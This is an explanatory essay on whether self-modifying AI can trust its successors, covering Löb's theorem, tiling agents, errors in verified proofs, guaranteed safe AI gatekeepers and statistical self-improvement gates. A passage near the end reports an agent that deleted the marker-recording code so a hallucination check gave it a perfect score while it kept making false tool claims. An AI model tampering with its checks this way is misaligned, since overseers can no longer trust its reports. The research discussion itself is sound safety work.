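Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this difficulty in their 2013 draft on tiling agents, so called because each agent's way of making decisions repeats in its successors, like tiles on a floor. They started with a simple agent that has a goal *G* and a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action leads to *G*.

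The parent agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If it could predict every action of the successor, it could prove that each one leads to *G*. But a better successor is worth building because it will think of things the parent did not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't say exactly what a character smarter than himself would do.

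The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved in *T* that its action leads to *G*.
2. So whatever action the successor takes, there is a proof in *T* that this action leads to *G*.
3. So the action leads to *G*.

The step from the second line to the third assumes that whatever *T* proves is true. The parent reasons in *T*, so it would have to prove this assumption in *T* itself, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't.

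Löb's theorem concerns any theory *T* of this kind and any statement φ. If *T* proves "if φ is provable in *T*, then φ is true", then *T* proves φ. The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, constructed so that *L* is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then φ". Suppose that *T* does prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Then one can argue within *T*:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then so is the equivalent sentence "if *L* is provable, then φ".
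2. If *L* is provable, it is also provable that *L* is provable, because anyone can check the proof.
3. Combining the two, φ is provable. By the assumption about *T*, φ is then true.
4. This shows that if *L* is provable, then φ is true. But that is exactly what *L* states, so *L* now has a proof.
5. Since *L* is provable, φ follows.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. A theory that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved that it never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it then does prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. For the parent, φ would be a statement such as "switching off the cooling system leads to *G*". If the parent could prove, for every such statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, it could also prove that every action leads to its goal, and its proofs would be worthless.

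The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, so it can't use such a proof to approve a successor that reasons the same way.

### A chain that has to end

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If *T*₀ is ordinary arithmetic, *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the axiom that everything provable in *T*₀ is true. *T*₂ extends *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₈. The agent that reasons in *T*₀ can't approve any successor by this argument, so the chain ends after ten successors.

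Combining all the theories on this ladder into a stronger one doesn't make the chain endless. An agent with the combined theory can trust any *Tₙ*, but it has to choose a particular *n* for its successor, and each later successor must use a smaller *n*. Logicians can extend the ladder with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends after finitely many steps.

In practice this limit is milder than it sounds. A parent with the combined theory could choose an *n* of a trillion, which is more than enough for Yudkowsky's billion changes. Many changes don't use up a step. If a new sorting routine provably gives the same outputs as the old one, only faster, the parent can approve it without relying on any future proof about the goal. The ladder is still a strange basis for an intelligent system. Each generation has to accept a weaker theory than its parent's only because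 the parent couldn't justify the same one, whereas people don't think they have to give up a principle of reasoning each time they delegate a decision.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways to make the chain endless. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and the power of their theories never falls below a level fixed at the start. Herreshoff's method uses an infinite list of different theories, while Fallenstein's uses the same theory for every generation and takes little knowledge of logic to follow.

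Her theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its central axiom is a limited form of trust: if a statement about κ is provable, then the statement is true of κ − 1, as long as κ is greater than 0. An agent may act when it can prove that its action will keep things safe for the next κ steps. Its successor, acting one step later, must prove safety for κ steps from that moment. The axiom lets the parent conclude that things will be safe for κ − 1 steps from that moment. Adding the step in between gives κ steps from the parent's own decision, as its rule requires. The parent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and rule.

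The axiom doesn't lead to a contradiction, because it holds whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true, so every theorem about κ is true of 0. If κ is 1, the axiom means only that provable statements are true of 0, which the previous step established. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number.

But the agent can't prove that κ is large, or even that it is greater than 0. People outside the system can see that the proof of safety works for every number and conclude that things will stay safe forever, but the agent can't draw that conclusion. The method also suits only some goals. For example, an agent can't use it to prove that it will find a cure within κ steps unless it has already found one, because the statement would have to be true for κ = 0.

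Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that their technical methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Neither method lets an agent simply conclude that whatever it proves is true.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to judge whether the second agent's reasoning justifies a particular action, which is much easier than giving it general permission to act. If the second agent provides a complete proof, for example, the first can check every line and reach the conclusion for itself. A machine that rewrites its own code could apply this idea by restricting which parts it may change. However, this approach gives up real delegation, because every action has to wait for the first agent, which may become a bottleneck as the second gets faster.

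Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two new logics that avoid this. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three rules:

- If something is provable, it is provable that it is provable.
- One may combine a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A.
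- Whatever has been proved may itself be stated as proved, within the theory.

An agent can fully trust its own conclusions only if its logic gives up or restricts either at least one of these rules or the sentences that refer to themselves. The agent then can't make some ordinary inferences about its own reasoning.

### Why probability was left open

A real agent can seldom prove that an action will achieve its goal, and can usually show only that one action is more likely to succeed than another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their agents to deterministic environments that the agents know only in part, and added what they called a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility. They left open what rule a probabilistic agent should use to approve changes to itself.

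Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action's expected utility is at least 90, and it builds a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may discover that the situation is worse than its parent thought and that no action reaches 90. It would then do nothing, even if doing nothing was worth 10 and an available action was worth 80. If the successor must instead choose the best action, it needs a way to compare the actions it has considered with those it has not yet had time to think of.

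Limited computing time makes this worse. An agent that can't finish a proof has to guess whether the statement is true, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements as well as for events. The ordinary laws of probability don't help here, because they assume an agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In 2013 there was no well-developed theory of reasoning under this sort of uncertainty.

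That year, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that gives up certainty might therefore be able to trust a successor like itself, though Armstrong didn't prove that any particular agent would do so.

### What holds for agents that maximise expected utility

Twelve years later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offered such results, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study agents that use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

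An agent's decision theory affects whether it wants to rewrite itself. In one example, a being that can predict people perfectly flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it asks you for $10. If it lands tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average. But most decision theories advise you to refuse once you have seen heads, because by then paying gains you nothing. An agent that foresaw this refusal would want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

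Demski and colleagues begin with an agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation, covering what to do in every situation it could meet. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do, not for how their code works. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because no agent could plan for everything at once, and one that did would have no later decision to trust.

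They then turn to an agent that chooses each action when the need arises, which can lead it into a trap. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is a 90% chance that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1, so it presses red, although pressing green twice would have been better. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to modify itself. One of the theorems assumes that such traps don't occur, and Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

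Their main result has the agent reason about its own later choices. Suppose it is considering a modification that would force one particular choice later on. The argument that this gains nothing is as follows:

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly and then making the forced choice voluntarily. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
2. That can't be worth more than the best available combination of an action now and a choice later.
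3. The agent expects to do at least as well as the best combination if it leaves the later choice to a process that looks for the best combination. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. It is certain that the later choice which is best on its own is also part of the best combination, so the two decisions don't need coordinating.
5. It knows that its later self will in fact choose by looking for the best action.

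The agent therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self alone. It doesn't need to know what that later self will choose, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. The agent also doesn't need to use a weaker theory for each successor.

However, the conditions require that a modification change only one of the agent's responses and not force any further modification. This excludes the long chains of changes that define a seed AI. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this restriction a good deal, but not completely, because the consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can't learn from experience whether such a change to itself is good.

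Faith in Joint Argmax is also a very strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which raises problems of self-reference that a full version of the proof would have to solve.

The model assumes that every modification works exactly as intended, which matters even more for the accumulation of risk. The theorem concerns whether an agent would want to replace its way of making decisions. Yudkowsky worried that a system that wants to keep its goals could corrupt them by mistake, which cannot happen in the model. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent might be indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone.

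### Later work, and how far it is from real systems

Attempts to remove the unrealistic assumptions mostly build on logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, so that no simple betting strategy can exploit its mistakes without limit. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join this research, mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. Such agents are hard to combine with updateless decision theory, because an agent that has hardly begun to compute can believe almost anything, which makes its early beliefs a poor basis for permanent commitments. Demski and colleagues conjecture some conditions that might solve this problem.

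*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated online manuscript, claims to go further. It allows the agent to misjudge its later choices and argues that the average misjudgement over time shrinks to zero as the agent learns. There is no sign that other researchers have checked the proofs. Even if they are correct, a vanishing average is weak protection against irreversible failures. If an agent made serious errors only at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, its average error would approach zero, but it would still make more than 31,000 serious errors in its first billion decisions. One version of the result also requires the agent to keep exploring its environment, which is dangerous if a single experiment can cause a catastrophe.

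All these agents are very different from a neural network that edits its own training code. Yudkowsky conceded this about the 2013 draft but defended the work as a first step, arguing that a theorist who can't solve such simple versions of the problem isn't ready for realistic ones. Demski and colleagues similarly say they start in the easiest place and hope to make the theorems more realistic from there. This is a reasonable way to begin, and the Löbian obstacle was worth finding because it affects any design in which a system has to justify general trust in its own proofs, whatever hardware it runs on.

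The defence gets weaker if the later steps don't come, and so far they have been small. Demski and colleagues expect that even the improved theorems they hope for will be "woefully unrealistic". *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, describes a harder version of the problem, where an AI has to build a more intelligent successor that is still trustworthy and helpful. None of the results above solves it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes formal work on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It adds that when a system revises the mechanism that chooses its successors, someone has to recheck any guarantees that held for the old mechanism. How to keep such guarantees over long sequences of updates is still an open question for systems based on language models.

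Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in AI companies, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His new model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

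## What remains uncertain after a proof

Suppose theorists found a way for agents to trust their successors' proofs, and engineers built a gate that accepts only proven changes. The system could still fail if a premise were false or a proof contained a mistake. Let *F* be a catastrophic failure, and let *W* mean that at least one premise or step of the proof is wrong. A failure happens either with *W* or without it, so

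P(*F*) = P(*F* and *W*) + P(*F* and not *W*)

The first term on the right is at most P(*W*), and the second is at most the chance of failure given that nothing is wrong. Therefore

P(*F*) ≤ P(*W*) + P(*F* given not *W*)

If the proof rules out failure altogether, the last term is zero, and the chance of failure is at most the chance of an error somewhere in the argument. If the proof only bounds the chance of failure, for example at 10⁻⁹, that bound replaces the last term.

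### When a risk of one in a billion means little

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total is

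0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a better calculation would barely lower it. If the scientists lowered their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the figure Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued about, the total would fall by a tenth of one percent.

The premise inequality gives a much higher limit here, about one in a thousand, because it allows for the possibility that a flawed argument always means disaster. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires knowing how likely disaster is when the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest number to estimate. For a seed AI, that number would be the chance that the system causes a catastrophe if its safety proof is wrong.

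A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for the RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, which put the risk of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported bound.

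The collider's safety argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw probably did no harm, but the people who switched the collider on did not know that.

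A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two proofs about a seed AI that assume the same model of its hardware will both fail if the model is wrong.

### What a machine check removes

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that published proofs sometimes contain errors, which limits how much confidence any proof can justify. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes a digital signature scheme whose inventors gave a four-page proof of its security. The proof contained an unnoticed mistake, and two years later other researchers showed how to break the scheme easily.

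If every line of a proof carried its own risk of error, say one in 10,000, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would contain about 1,300 errors. A program that checks every line removes most of this risk. But the formal system itself might be inconsistent, as Yudkowsky conceded in a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted. It is also uncertain whether the checker works, and whether the theorem correctly describes the real system and what people want from it.

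### Four places where errors enter

A proof shows that a system meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, but the specification may leave out something important. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could efficiently factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it did not cover that attack.

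A typing error can make a proof's premises contradictory. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example for Coq, a widely used proof checker. Suppose a programmer means to state the axiom that some value is a natural number below 10, but types "below 0". No such number exists, so the axiom is contradictory, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A gate that used this axiom could accept a safety proof for any rewrite, including an unsafe one. The programmer can prevent this by first proving that at least one number satisfies the condition.

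Even specifications that experts have reviewed contain errors. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports several in code that Amazon's cloud division had already verified. In one case, the verifiers had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in to save work, and a fault in the stand-in hid an error in the specification. After learning of another bug, Amazon audited the code library and related ones and found many similar problems.

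The model of the world can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, which produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Proofs about encryption usually leave out the computer's power consumption and radiation, which attackers can sometimes use to break the encryption.

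Hardware matters especially to the case for guarantees, because *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls a computer chip a "highly deterministic environment". Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares describe an exception in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A proof from a circuit diagram might show that a certain program can't change the middle one of three neighbouring memory cells. In a rowhammer attack, the program rapidly and repeatedly changes the two outer cells, and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the middle one. The proof may contain no mistake, but real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

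A seed AI looking for faster code might find such an effect without intending an attack. Random memory errors are a separate problem, because they can recur at every change. If a random fault makes the gate accept a ruinous change once in 10¹⁵ decisions, the risk over a billion decisions is about one in a million. Running each check on several machines would reduce this risk further, but would not help against a weakness they all share.

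The proof checker is also software, so it can have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug found per year in Coq. One bug, involving data types with more than 255 alternative forms, allowed users to prove a false statement. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that such bugs have affected CompCert, the verified compiler they studied, because its designers would have had to exploit one by accident, without any reader of the code noticing, and produce a fault rare enough to escape testing.

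Trusting the proof checker is reasonable for a program written by people who want their proofs to be right. It is less reasonable for a seed AI that searches automatically for anything the checker will accept, because the search may find a bug in the checker that no person would have found. A second, independently written checker would help.

### Bugs in verified software

The developers of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of C code, proved that the code meets its specification. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that they found 160 bugs in the code, 16 through testing and 144 while verifying it. This count does not include any bugs that remained after the proof.

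Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified programs that let several computers work together as one reliable service. They read the code, tested it under simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | One specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |
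| Verification tools | 3 | Two bugs could let incorrect programs pass |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | One server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | Researchers found none in more than eight months of searching |

The 16 bugs were in components at the edge of the verified code, typically a few hundred lines long, where its assumptions about the real network, disk and tools could fail. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test this boundary detected 13 of them. The proofs worked as intended for the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and where the same study found many bugs even in mature unverified systems.

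The results come from three research prototypes, and a search for bugs can't show that none remain. But they give a good reason to use proof and testing together. A proof about a seed AI would need much broader assumptions, covering people and institutions as well as networks and disks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to state such assumptions openly and prove safety relative to them. Their design has three parts:

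- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The guarantee may be a proof covering every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves as the verifier uses more computing power. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification and should err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. By the premise inequality, the chance of a violation is at most the chance that the world model, the specification or the verifier is wrong, plus any limit the verifier has certified.

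Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even a million safe miles by a driverless car may be weak evidence of safety in later years if people start driving more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history supports their call for theory, but bridge engineers seldom rely on formal proof.

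Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI may run any computation, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper would only have to check the proof, not analyse billions of trained weights, and checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it was hard. If the AI proposes to rewrite its own code, the world model has to cover everything the new version might do.

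### The dispute over the world model

One critic doubted that anyone could build a good enough world model. He pointed to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification on the onboard computer system, but their guarantee covered only design errors in that system, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

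The critic found the hope of using proofs to prevent biological attacks even less plausible. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any job that lacks a proof of safety. The critic argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modellers would also need measurements to start from, and a recent map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof about a machine's design, someone would have to check that the machine in the laboratory matched the design.

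One of the 2024 paper's co-authors replied that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, to show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That would mean modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of about 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposed a simpler approach, a machine that makes only sequences from an approved list. The proof would then cover the machine's controls, and a safety board would make the biological judgement.

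The co-author also suggested comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup if the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover. This could work well for an electricity grid. For a seed AI, the backup might be an earlier version, and the proof would have to show that the new version can't prevent the earlier one from being restored.

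The co-author accepted that the approach is more limited than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Formal models suit supply chains and power grids better than chatbots, and the approach is meant for AI that can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A seed AI might start below that limit and improve past it. The rowhammer attack shows that a program can also exploit a physical effect missing from the model without discovering new physics.

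Another researcher, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to powerful AI in the near future when asked why it matters. He also doubted that anyone could build cautious models that were still useful. A model that treats every unknown effect as a possible catastrophe is safe, but it forbids almost everything. This is the most serious problem for a seed AI, because its rewrites can have many unknown effects.

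He also called monitoring pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. This overlooks guarantees that depend on a world model, since monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. But that may happen too late if the model's first wrong prediction results in a catastrophe.

Another objector asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, since the approach is supposed to contain AI that can manipulate people. The co-author had proposed accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can't hide a message in its choice between several correct answers. This works for some mathematical questions, but many different programs can do the same job, so a rewrite of the AI's code would rarely be the only correct one. For such cases, the co-author would instead limit how much information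 the AI's choice of answer can carry.

The doubters also called the approach vaporware. A supporter answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test the approach. Some of the money comes from ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), written at ARIA, had proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA has paid researchers to develop a language for writing such models. In August 2026 it moved this work into a research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

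Machines have become much better at writing proofs. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at theorem proving by 2026, and the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that year suggests they were not far off. This progress helps the verifier most. But the critics mainly doubted the world model and the specification, and a better theorem prover can't show whether either of them fits the real world.

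### What Yudkowsky and Soares asked for in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" with "No." They do not want humanity to wait for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, and consider such a proof "probably not possible even in principle". They think this standard probably wouldn't be worth meeting even if it were possible, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

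Much of this agrees with the 2013 post, which disclaimed absolute safety and recommended proof only for certain changes to code running on a chip. It did not promise a proof that the system would behave well in the world. MIRI drew the same distinction that October, suggesting that Yudkowsky meant proofs about an AI's internal structure. Readers could easily have misunderstood him, because in 2008 he had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase.

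Views on how necessary proof is have changed. In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he could see to create Friendly AI was for programmers with deep insight into intelligence to build a mind whose self-modifications would be provably correct or provably not catastrophic. In 2013, MIRI's message was that a proven design might work and an unproven one definitely would not. The 2025 answer doesn't repeat this demand for proof, but it doesn't withdraw the narrower claim about self-modification either, because the question was about how an AI behaves in the world.

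In 2013, Yudkowsky worried about a small chance of failure that recurs every time an AI changes itself. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead presents disaster as the expected result of growing a superintelligence with present knowledge, and rejects the idea that this is a "tail risk". If that is right, the accumulation of small risks hardly matters for such a system, because its goals would be wrong before its first change. The 2013 argument applies to a system whose goals are good enough to be worth preserving.

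### Doubt in the premises instead of doubt at every step

When all of a gate's proofs share the same premises, the risk of a false premise stays the same however many changes the gate approves. With five premises, each having a 0.2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 1%, even if the errors are related.

The main advantage of a proof is that people can examine five fixed statements at length, whereas separate tests would have to show a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ for each of a billion changes, which is impractical. Independent teams can look for counterexamples, engineers can test the hardware and the code around the verified part, and a second checker can repeat the proofs. Even so, a 0.2% risk of error would be very hard to justify for a specification of an AI's goals. MIRI considered that specification much harder to write than one for security or ordinary safety,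 partly because it involves a lot of philosophy.

The advantage also depends on the premises staying the same. A seed AI may move to new hardware, adopt a new architecture or gain new ways of acting, and each of these may require a new premise. If one change in a million requires a new premise, a billion changes add a thousand. If each new premise has an independent 0.2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 86%. A false premise need not cause a catastrophe, but the proofs would no longer rule one out. To keep the advantage of proof, the designers would have to ensure that very few changes require a new premise.

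## Self-modification allowed by statistical test

Some programs already rewrite themselves and rely on tests where Schmidhuber required proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they thought nobody could prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

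Their program starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
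3. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The language model itself stays frozen. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the modified agents had become better at improving agents. Keeping low-scoring agents also helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

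The Polyglot result also shows why a good score can mislead. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, a score of 38% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the top score among many candidates is often partly due to luck.

A larger sample would not have prevented another failure. Zhang and colleagues also used the program to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they hadn't run. Their check relied on markers that the software recorded whenever an agent used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions told it not to change the markers. It still made false claims, but the check could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden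 the checking code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

### A gate with an error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, designed a gate that protects against lucky scores. They proposed it in October 2025 and have since revised the paper. The gate compares each candidate with the incumbent, the version currently in use:

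1. The system proposes a change by any method it likes, and may first try it out on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the method of drawing test cases.
3. Before seeing any results, the gate reserves part of a fixed error budget for this test. The reserved part is the highest chance it will allow of adopting the candidate if it is no improvement.
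4. The gate runs both versions on the same freshly drawn cases and records the difference between their scores on each.
5. If the evidence is strong enough for the reserved error level, the gate adopts the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent.

The reserved part is used up even if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted. Otherwise a system could keep restarting a test until the candidate passed by chance.

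Let δ be the total budget and α*ₖ* the part reserved for the *k*th test. A wrong adoption means that the gate adopts a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the incumbent's. The main theorem limits the chance that this ever happens:

1. If the *k*th candidate is no improvement, the gate adopts it with probability at most α*ₖ*, whatever happened in earlier tests.
2. If the candidate is an improvement, adopting it isn't wrong. So the chance of a wrong adoption at the *k*th test is at most α*ₖ*.
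3. By the union bound, which limits the chance of any of several events to the sum of their chances, the chance of any wrong adoption is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …
4. The gate sets these levels so that their sum never exceeds δ.

To keep the total of the levels below 0.05, the gate can set the level for test *k* to α*ₖ* = 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. The first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the third about 0.0042. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the first *K* levels total 0.05 × [1 − 1/(*K* + 1)], which is below 0.05 for any number of tests.

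So with a probability of at least 95%, every change the gate ever adopts raises the average score. The tests don't have to be independent, and a candidate may depend on everything that happened before. This answers the worry that every change brings another chance of error, because those chances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. But the theorem assumes that each test is valid when it is run, and it concerns only the average score.

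### How large the tests have to be

If scores run from 0 to 1, each comparison gives a difference between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *n* such differences exceeds the true gain by more than √(2 ln(1/α*ₖ*)/*n*) with probability at most α*ₖ*. The gate therefore adopts a candidate only if the observed average is larger than this margin.

The average can also come out too low. If the true gain is μ, the observed average falls short of it by more than √(2 ln(1/β)/*n*) with a probability of at most β. So the gate finds the improvement with a probability of at least 1 − β if μ is larger than the two margins combined, which means that

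*n* > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α*ₖ*) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose a candidate's true gain is 0.05, or five percentage points if the score is a success rate, and the gate should have a 90% chance of finding it. Then β is 0.1, and these numbers of pairs are enough:

| Test | Error level | Pairs of scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.025 | about 9,500 |
| Thousandth | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 25,000 |
| Millionth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 40,000 |
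| Billionth | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 54,000 |

From the first test to the millionth, the error level falls by a factor of 500 billion while the sample grows only about fourfold, because sample size depends on the logarithm of the error level. The size of the gain matters much more. A gain of 0.005 needs a hundred times as many pairs, or about 950,000 at the first test, so the number of pairs needed will rise steeply if a system runs out of large improvements.

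By the millionth test, the error level is far below 10⁻¹¹, which is how low the chance of catastrophe per change would have to be with a billion dangerous changes. But the error level, like Steinhardt's 10⁻¹⁰⁰, is the chance that a test result is misleading, and the adopted system may still fail much more often than that.

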